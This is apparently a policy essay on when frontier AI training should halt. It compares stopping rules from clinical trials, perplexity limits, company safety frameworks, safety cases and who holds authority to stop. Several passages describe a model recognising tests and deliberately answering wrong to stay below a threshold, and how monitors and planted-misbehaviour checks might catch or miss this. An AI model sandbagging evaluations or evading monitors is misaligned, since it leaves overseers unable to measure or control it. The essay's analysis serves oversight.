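| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
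| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 5% |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first, when there are few patients and the results vary widely, and ends close to the usual 5% significance level. It is set in terms of the standardised difference, which is the gap between the groups divided by the typical size of a gap due to chance. With five looks, the standardised difference needed at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last.

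This protection requires little extra data. The kidney trial in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for three looks at the data, which raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560.

### Stopping for harm on weaker evidence

Those boundaries were designed mainly for stopping when a treatment works. Tyson and colleagues think less evidence should probably be enough to stop for harm, because a doctor's first duty is to do no harm. Stopping for benefit also requires enough evidence to persuade other doctors to change how they treat patients, whereas the main purpose of stopping for harm is to protect the people in the trial.

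A trial can require much less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* is the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, with interim analyses after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the patients had enrolled. At the first analysis, the standardised difference had to reach 4.33 to stop for benefit but only 2.37 to stop for harm. If the drugs did nothing, the result would cross the benefit threshold by chance in about one in 130,000 trials and the harm threshold in about one in 110. By the third analysis, the two thresholds were equal.

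Not every trial follows this pattern. In *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial of ways to restart the heart, the investigators would stop for harm only on a result that chance would produce less than once in 2,000 trials. Tyson and colleagues explain that investigators might be this strict because many future patients may go without a good treatment if it is wrongly judged harmful.

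The same weighing of errors can set the threshold for an AI halt. In the earlier example of a training run that might have a hidden defect, pausing lost 0.5, and continuing with a defective run lost 15 on balance (a harm of 20 less a benefit of 5). If the pause is sure to reveal any defect, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a defect is above 0.5 ÷ 15, or one in 30. A manager who waits until a defect is more likely than not is using a threshold of one in two, which is fifteen times too high.

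With a trigger set at one in 30, however, 29 of every 30 alarms will be false. A company using such a trigger should tell its staff and investors to expect this, or people will probably stop taking halts seriously after several needless ones.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A model in training changes between tests, so a good result in May is only weak evidence about the model in June. In a drug trial, by contrast, the drug stays the same, so each new patient adds evidence about it.

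Trial boundaries also guard mainly against false alarms. If a developer applied the O'Brien-Fleming values to signs of danger, it could hardly ever stop at the first test, however suspicious the result. Developers usually hope for a pass, so repeating a test until the model passes can falsely reassure them. The Heron that should fail has a 15% chance of passing one test, but a 56% chance of passing at least one of five. A developer should either let the first failure decide or say in advance how it will combine the results.

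The most important difference from measuring a tumour is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a passage quoted in David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training. Adding questions does not solve this problem. Suppose Heron could answer 28% of the questions but recognises three in ten as a test and gets those wrong. It will score just under 20%, below the threshold, whether there are 100 questions or 10,000.

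Testers can disguise some test questions as ordinary requests and watch what the model does in real use. They can also treat any sign that the model recognises a test as a loss of measurement, which is why Heron's new rule includes a line about such signs. But a model that recognised every test and gave no sign of it would get past all of these precautions.

### Pachocki's perplexity limit

In a post on 22 November 2026, "Perplexity and Intelligence", Pachocki asked developers to agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. This trigger does not depend on guessing which capability to test for.

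A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average surprise at the tokens that actually come:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on through all *n* tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0, and one that gave each a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this score. In the 50% case it is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

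OpenAI tested its models on internal code that it had kept out of their training. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports the figures in the first two columns below. The third column converts them into the typical probability given to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
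| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, which for a language model means better prediction. He admits that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for it today. This is the reason to use a general measure. Developers can also track it during pretraining, so they can stop before the more capable model exists.

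Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The limit would trigger the halt and the milestone would allow work to resume, but neither is fully defined. According to PYMNTS, Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Reuters reports that Sam Altman backed the idea, but no other developer had agreed to it when the post appeared.

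Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki lists himself. Companies train and test on different data, so their perplexity figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It does not measure progress after pretraining, particularly chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will accompany larger gains in ability, so a limit that looks distant may be very close.

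The omission of later training is the most damaging of these. A company could stop pretraining at the limit and keep making the same model more dangerous through reinforcement learning. The omission also weakens the evidence for the window, because if reasoning improves a model's mathematics without changing its perplexity, the breakthroughs at 0.76 may have come in large part from training that the figure does not measure.

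Manheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. He says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 90. The company that cuts the passage into 100 tokens gets a log-perplexity of 0.90, while the one that cuts it into 130 gets 0.69. If falling below 0.70 triggered a halt, only the second company would have to stop.

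Several OpenAI employees replied that the post was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment would not be hard. They are right that the calculation is easy. Developers could divide the total surprise by the number of characters instead, and Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* offers another way to correct for differences in tokenization. Part of Manheim's complaint is that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

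*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically that a model with lower perplexity is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose two models have to choose between two tokens. One is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, which gives it a log-perplexity of 0.67. The other is right 70% of the time but always 95% confident, and its confident mistakes raise its log-perplexity to 0.93. A trigger that halts research when log-perplexity falls below a set limit could therefore stop the less accurate model and let the more accurate one continue.

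Developers might also cheat. In a reply to Manheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities its makers care about. Manheim thinks a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple. Stein-Perlman adds that companies would keep finding better methods while they waited at the limit, and could advance quickly once it was lifted.

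A perplexity limit could be a useful early warning if an outsider measured perplexity on text that no developer had seen. It should be used alongside capability tests on the finished model, because it can't detect what later training adds.

### Waiting periods for AI that builds AI

Stein-Perlman prefers rules that do not depend on measuring capability so precisely, including delays before a new model is used. Eight days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic adopted such a delay. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

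The danger in question is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, and those build better ones in turn. Amodei expects that models may soon be able to do this without human intervention or understanding. He wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that a qualified agency could extend.

A waiting period limits how quickly new generations of models can follow one another. If each generation needs help from the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. The faster progress is, the larger the proportional delay. If a generation takes 120 days, a 14-day wait adds 12%, but if AI cut those 120 days to 14, the same wait would double the time.

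Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. If control is lost after six more generations, he calculates, the waits would delay the disaster by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. His calculation leaves out anything people might discover during the waits and use to prevent the disaster, but 14 days is not long for making discoveries. Anthropic froze its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and still missed faults.

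According to The Straits Times, Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from going straight to work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. That is reasonable for an experiment if the boundaries of the rule hold. But Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities. A tool that engineers build to find bugs in safety software may also speed up the next training run. Older models can keep helping during the delay, and METR found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

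The wait also ends after 14 days, whatever the tests have found. Anthropic could fix this by making 14 days the minimum and keeping the new model out of capability research until it has also passed specified tests.

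## What company policies commit to

Most leading AI developers have published a safety policy that includes some condition for stopping. Many of these policies follow from an agreement at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

The promised action is very strong, but each company sets its own trigger. A company that called a risk intolerable only if it was likely to kill a million people could sign and change little. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) said it remained committed to its Seoul promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found policies from twelve companies but none from six others that had promised one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.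 Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a policy.

### Five policies compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an explicit rule for halting development. The company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

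OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI may continue developing a High model under tighter security, but will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

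On a literal reading, that halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard down. But the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of a Critical model during development, so OpenAI presumably means that the safeguards must also work. The halting rule should have included that requirement.

The trigger may also fire late. OpenAI normally tests a model before deploying it, and tests earlier only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. A model could therefore pass the Critical threshold some time before anyone checked. One of the two Critical thresholds for self-improvement also has a built-in delay, because AI must produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company will have built about three new generations before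 the trigger fires. The other threshold, a superhuman AI research scientist, could be met sooner if people could agree on how to recognise one.

OpenAI uses "holistic judgment", informed by test scores, to make the decision. It does not say how sure it must be that a safeguard works. For this reason, ailabwatch concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", though it thought the new version was clearly better than the old one.

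In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still citing the April 2025 version of the framework, although in that version it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

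The other companies use quite different rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.0 of February 2026, makes a pause depend on the company's position in the race. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company may respond by putting deployment or development on hold if a model is close to a dangerous capability and the available safeguards may be insufficient. In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable one of the company's catastrophe scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows the best security practices, and Meta could not reduce the risk. In August 2025, xAI promised to shut down a running system temporarily if leaving it on would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe.

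| Policy | Trigger | What stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Serious risk, together with a significant lead over competitors | Development, for a time | No promise to pause without the lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High capability without sufficient safeguards | Deployment | OpenAI may lower the safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical capability | Further development | The same, and the tests may come late |
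| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A dangerous capability is near and safeguards may fall short | Possibly deployment or development | The company only "may" stop |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model would uniquely enable a listed catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Development | The model is no longer unique once a rival offers the same help |
| xAI, August 2025 | Leaving a system on would unjustifiably raise the chance of catastrophe | The running system, temporarily | No fixed measurement of the danger |

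The word "uniquely" in Meta's policy makes the trigger depend on what other companies have released. Suppose Meta's new model could break into a well-protected network from start to finish. Meta must stop if no other model can do this, but if a rival released a similar model last month, Meta could argue that its own enables nothing new. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by comparing the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that a rival's release cannot change.

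### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and attached safeguards to each. Anthropic would pause training if its models' capabilities were growing faster than it could put the required safeguards in place, and could resume once the safeguards were ready. The condition for resuming therefore addressed the reason for pausing, as it had in the biologists' request of 1974.

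That version had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the exception also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, the same capability threshold without equivalent protection. The rationale was that Anthropic would be adding little to the risk in that case. If it did so, it would have to publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

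Version 3.0 removed the pledge in February 2026. If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promised to pause. Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". That is a reasonable argument if a less careful company would take Anthropic's place, but version 2.2 already had an exception for rivals who went ahead without safeguards. The new condition also releases Anthropic from pausing when its closest rival is just as careful, and Kaplan's argument is much weaker in that case.

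Anthropic's defenders can say that the company was at least honest in withdrawing a promise it did not expect to keep, since rivals and governments might otherwise have relied on it. Critics reply that a promise to pause is needed most when competition is close, because managers are then most tempted to continue. By Amodei's own account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new condition may seldom apply.

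Critics also question how much Anthropic would lose by falling behind. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could make its competitors safer even if it were in second place, and that racing to stay in front encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes in a footnote that his strategy of influencing rivals by example still works for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic would lose only some of its influence by pausing, which is a weaker reason to abandon the pledge than losing all of it.

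A lead still affects whether a pause will help. If a company is three months ahead and needs two months to install a safeguard, it can pause to install it and still be in front. If it needs six months, a rival will overtake it halfway through, and the benefit of pausing depends on how careful that rival is. A policy could require a pause whenever the lead is longer than the time needed for the safeguard, whereas the word "significant" leaves managers to decide how long a lead is enough after the danger has appeared.

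Anthropic has since taken voluntary measures, including the six-week delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research. Amodei calls such measures first steps, which the company hopes to formalise over time.

### When rivals go ahead

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. This exception, which does not cancel the safeguards, is narrower than press summaries suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one, although it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk".

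OpenAI must then judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful company set the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a reckless rival's block 40%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 41% and remain more protective, and every other company with a similar clause could do the same.

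The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because each company could correctly find that its own change added little. In the earlier example, the five companies each passed the net-harm test this way but together made the world worse off. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively over time. A safer exception would count the combined effect of every company using it, or would expire after a few months unless an outsider renewed it.

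OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models when it makes its ordinary judgement about whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it does not apply the three conditions there. A rival's carelessness could therefore affect a decision even when OpenAI has not announced that it is using the exception.

Google DeepMind has a looser reservation, saying that its adoption of its own safety protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. The company may be honestly describing the burden of the protocols, or holding out for a shared rule, but outsiders can't tell which protocols it would keep if a rival refused to adopt similar ones.

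The OpenAI Charter of 2018, by contrast, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a rival project and start assisting it if the project is safety-conscious, has compatible values, and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

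This clause would be valuable in a close race, because the company behind would have no reason to cut corners to catch up. But OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor shared its values and was close to success. Both judgements would hurt it commercially, and the Charter does not assign either one to an outsider. The clause also fits less well with OpenAI's recent *People must remain in control of the future*, in which the company favours an industry where many companies can succeed over a race with a single winner.

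### The right to amend

Every company can rewrite its own policy. It needs this power because a threshold that made sense for one generation of models may be useless for the next, but it can also use the power to remove a trigger that is about to be met.

xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeds those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final policy, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI may have had a good reason, such as a flaw in the tests, but outsiders could only guess. OpenAI at least publishes a list of changes with its framework, which makes it easier to see where a commitment has become weaker.

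A company that keeps the right to amend its policy can limit the damage amendments might do by publishing each change with its reasons, delaying any weakening by 90 days, and keeping the old rule for any model that has already reached a threshold. It could still correct a faulty test, but not in the week that a model failed it.

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates that framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine may encourage companies to write vague commitments, since it is harder to prove that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

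Some companies also keep separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic writes one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and contains the practices that go beyond the law. Anyone who relies on a halting condition needs to check which document contains it, because a regulator may have no power to enforce a condition that appears only outside the compliance document.

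### Grading the policies

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm wording such as "we will" scoring higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored risk governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked the results for consistency.

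One requirement is that a company commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot achieve the level of protection a risk demands, and to staying paused until it can. The researchers place this under risk analysis and evaluation, along with requirements to state how much risk the company will accept and to set measurable thresholds.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
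|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The second column is only a rough guide to the strength of a company's promise to pause, because it also covers several other things. The researchers' comments on wording are more useful. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say or a veto. None scored as high as 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate, and policies often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable terms.

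These scores should be read with care because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and draws on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers graded documents rather than conduct, so a company could score well by promising tests and then setting the pass mark too low. They also acknowledge that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a broader range of practices, gives Meta only 5%.

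Anthropic's top ranking is also out of date. The researchers graded version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the pledge to pause, and finished before version 3.0 came out.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. On governance, which includes who decides and who checks the decision, it would score 75%. At least one company has already made each of these commitments, so a company that calls one impractical has to explain why a competitor could make it.

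### Safety cases for training

Most of these policies let work continue until somebody finds evidence of danger. An alternative is to require a safety case before work continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or training run is acceptably safe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and chemicals, which have used it for decades. The argument should cover a system from development until after deployment. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that frontier AI developers typically make. For Heron, the company could argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon, that its safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that knowledge, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it fails once a model passes a dangerous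 threshold. OpenAI could no longer use it for Astra's hacking ability, for example, and would have to rely on the model's safeguards or behaviour.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case. The paper calls this ideal an "aspirational north star" because new and unpredictable behaviour emerges as models become more capable, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation.

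OpenAI published guidelines on what such a case should contain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of them. Developers should check the training tasks for ways to cheat, and attack their own test environments to find gaps before a model does. They should store records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter.

Two of the guidelines could work as triggers. One is that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that block further progress. The other is that they should have a monitor that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run when it detects a dangerous action. An automatic pause avoids the delay of finding someone with authority to stop the run, but it stops only that run, and only if the monitor detects the problem.

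The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal deployment or release. A company could therefore stop training a model for lack of a safety case and keep using the latest version to write its code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and again before release. These measures close much of the gap for a model that has not yet been deployed, but they don't settle what happens to one that employees are already using when a new danger appears.

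The value of a safety case also depends on who can reject it, because the people who want a run to continue will normally write it and can choose the evidence that suits them. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that OpenAI's proposals would be enough, but thought they would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if the company carried them out in full. That seems fair, because even a biased argument gives a critic specific claims to test, and there is very little to test in a policy under which the company "may" pause.

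### Two promises from November 2026

On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each made a broader promise. Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI published its own post a few hours later, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in the post that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They also asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

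| Part of a halting condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Work | AI development, with no stage named | Superintelligence, with no line to mark where it begins |
| Trigger | "We" come to believe that building AI safely is impossible | Building it would surrender human control |
| Decision-maker | "We" | "We" |
| Action | Stop | Never build it |
| Resumption criterion | None | None in the promise itself |

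Amodei's trigger is harder to reach than it appears. Taken literally, his promise would not apply if Anthropic's staff concluded that their next model was too dangerous to train but still believed that somebody with better methods could build AI safely. It also requires people who founded a company on the belief that AI can be built safely to change their minds, and nobody outside can observe what they believe. Amodei could make the promise testable by naming a result that would change his mind, such as a second serious escape after the company had fixed the cause of the first.

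In its promise, OpenAI states which of two outcomes it prefers. No company plans to surrender human control, so each can describe whatever it is building as the acceptable kind. In the same post, OpenAI also proposes more definite limits based on perplexity and other tests. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. For the first, they would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. But OpenAI calculated its published perplexity figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and it does not specify in the post who would enforce the limits.

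Some of OpenAI's other statements are closer to a usable rule. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. This specifies which work is restricted and puts the burden of proof on the developer. In a post that month, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that the decision to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

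Neither of the November promises has an exception for rivals. If the companies mean them literally, Anthropic would stop even if a competitor was about to overtake it, and OpenAI would refuse to build an uncontrollable superintelligence even if someone else was building one. This goes further than either company's formal policy. But the companies give up little by promising this while the triggers remain so vague.

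OpenAI could turn its promise into a halting condition using ideas it has already endorsed. For example, it could set a perplexity limit, measured by an outside evaluator on text no developer has seen, and commit not to start any pretraining run it expects to cross that limit until its monitors pass a test. The evaluator would plant 100 examples of misbehaviour in the records of OpenAI's latest model, and the monitors would have to catch at least 95. These numbers would need as much justification as Heron's, but a journalist or regulator could then ask OpenAI whether it had passed, and the company would have to answer yes or no.

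## Who decides

Suppose OpenAI adopted that rule, and its monitors caught 94 of the planted examples, one fewer than it requires. Someone would still have to tell the engineers not to start, while colleagues argued that two of the missed examples were unfair. Ideally, that person would see the evidence early, have the power to stop the work, and lose little by stopping it. No candidate in or around an AI company meets all three requirements.

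| Candidate | What they can see | What they can stop | What they stand to lose by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Test results, first and in most detail | Their own team's work | Standing with colleagues, promotion, the value of their shares |
| Chief executive | Whatever staff report, plus the finances | Everything | The company's lead, a fortune, perhaps the job |
| Internal safety committee | Test results and safety documents | Only what the chief executive lets it stop | Members' careers and shares |
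| Board | Summaries that managers prepare | Everything, if staff comply | The company's value and the loyalty of its staff |
| Trust that appoints directors | What directors and managers pass on | Nothing directly, but it can replace directors | Little money, but perhaps its own powers |
| Embedded evaluator | Much of what employees see, within an agreed scope | Nothing so far | Access to the company |
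| Outside auditor | Records the company supplies | Nothing, but it can refuse its approval | The client's fees |
| Any employee | Their own corner of the work | Their own task | Their job |

The research lead can act fastest. In 2024, Logan Graham's job at Anthropic included working out when a model was too dangerous to release, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. But the lead works with the people whose project would stop. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned that without hard constraints it is easy "to do motivated reasoning" and cut tests short to keep up with rivals.

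A committee spreads the blame for an unpopular decision across several people. The leaders of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation brings in new opinions, but a chair who will soon need another post in the company has a reason not to offend the people who run it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group only advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions.

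A board can dismiss the chief executive, but it needs the staff to accept the decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because he had misled its members. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned. Directors who ordered an expensive halt could face a similar revolt, although the OpenAI dispute wasn't about halting a project.

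Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. They elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that Trust-appointed directors have held a majority since April 2026.

The trustees' power is less secure than this suggests. The seven founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which analyzes the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In June, before that filing became public, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

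Even with secure powers, the trustees would be too slow to act on a trigger like Heron's. They would have to hear about the problem, persuade or replace the directors, and wait for the directors to instruct the chief executive, all within a day. They are better placed to choose directors who will support a halt than to order one.

### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

The doctors who run a clinical trial usually hope the treatment works, and its maker has often paid for the trial. In many trials the doctors don't know which patients are receiving the treatment, so that their hopes can't bias their judgement. Someone else therefore has to watch for harm, and in large trials this is usually a data and safety monitoring board.

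1. Before the trial starts, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) appoints a few outsiders, typically doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. They must not work on the trial or profit from its result.
2. The members and the sponsor agree on a written charter covering how often the board will meet, which data it will see, how it will reach decisions, and which stopping boundaries will guide it.
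3. At each meeting, a statistician from outside the trial team shows the members unblinded data, meaning results that reveal which patients had which treatment.
4. The members discuss these results in private. They recommend that the sponsor continue, change, suspend or stop the trial, but keep the data to themselves so that the trial can stay blind if it goes on.
5. The sponsor decides. If it ignores advice to stop, a regulator or an ethics committee may stop the trial anyway.

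Heron's makers could copy most of this. They could appoint five outsiders who own no shares in the company, send them the raw test results the same day staff get them, and write the triggers into a charter. Engineers learn a lot about a model by working on it, so blinding would have to take another form. The company can hide the test questions from them, so that nobody can train Heron to answer those questions badly and stay below the threshold.

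A trial's board may meet only every few months, but Heron's training must stop within a day, so the head of safety should stop it first and the board should then decide whether the alarm was real. The board would also lack a regulator to back up its advice. The company could partly make up for this by promising to publish each of the board's recommendations within a week, along with the company's reasons if it disagreed.

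### Stop-work authority

The first person to notice a gas leak on an oil rig may be its most junior worker. US rules for offshore drilling therefore require operators to give everyone on the rig stop-work authority, the right and the duty to halt a job that poses an imminent danger.

A worker who sees such a danger tells the people doing the job to stop, and they must obey at once, whatever their rank. The person in charge of the job makes sure it stops safely, and the crew deals with the hazard. Work resumes when one designated person decides that the danger has passed, and the decision is recorded in writing. Operators must let workers use this authority without fear of reprisal.

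In an AI laboratory, an engineer would need a control that pauses a training run directly, because a message to a manager could sit unread overnight. A pause need not waste much work, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and can resume from the latest one. The chips do stand idle in the meantime.

The greater difficulty is that many of the stops will be mistaken, because signs of deception in a model's records may not be as obvious as a gas leak usually is. If 100 employees can stop a run, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so needlessly in a given month, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The company can tolerate this if one employee's stop lasts only a day and the monitoring board must approve any extension.

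Protecting the people who stop the work may be harder. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the attack from outside. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information.

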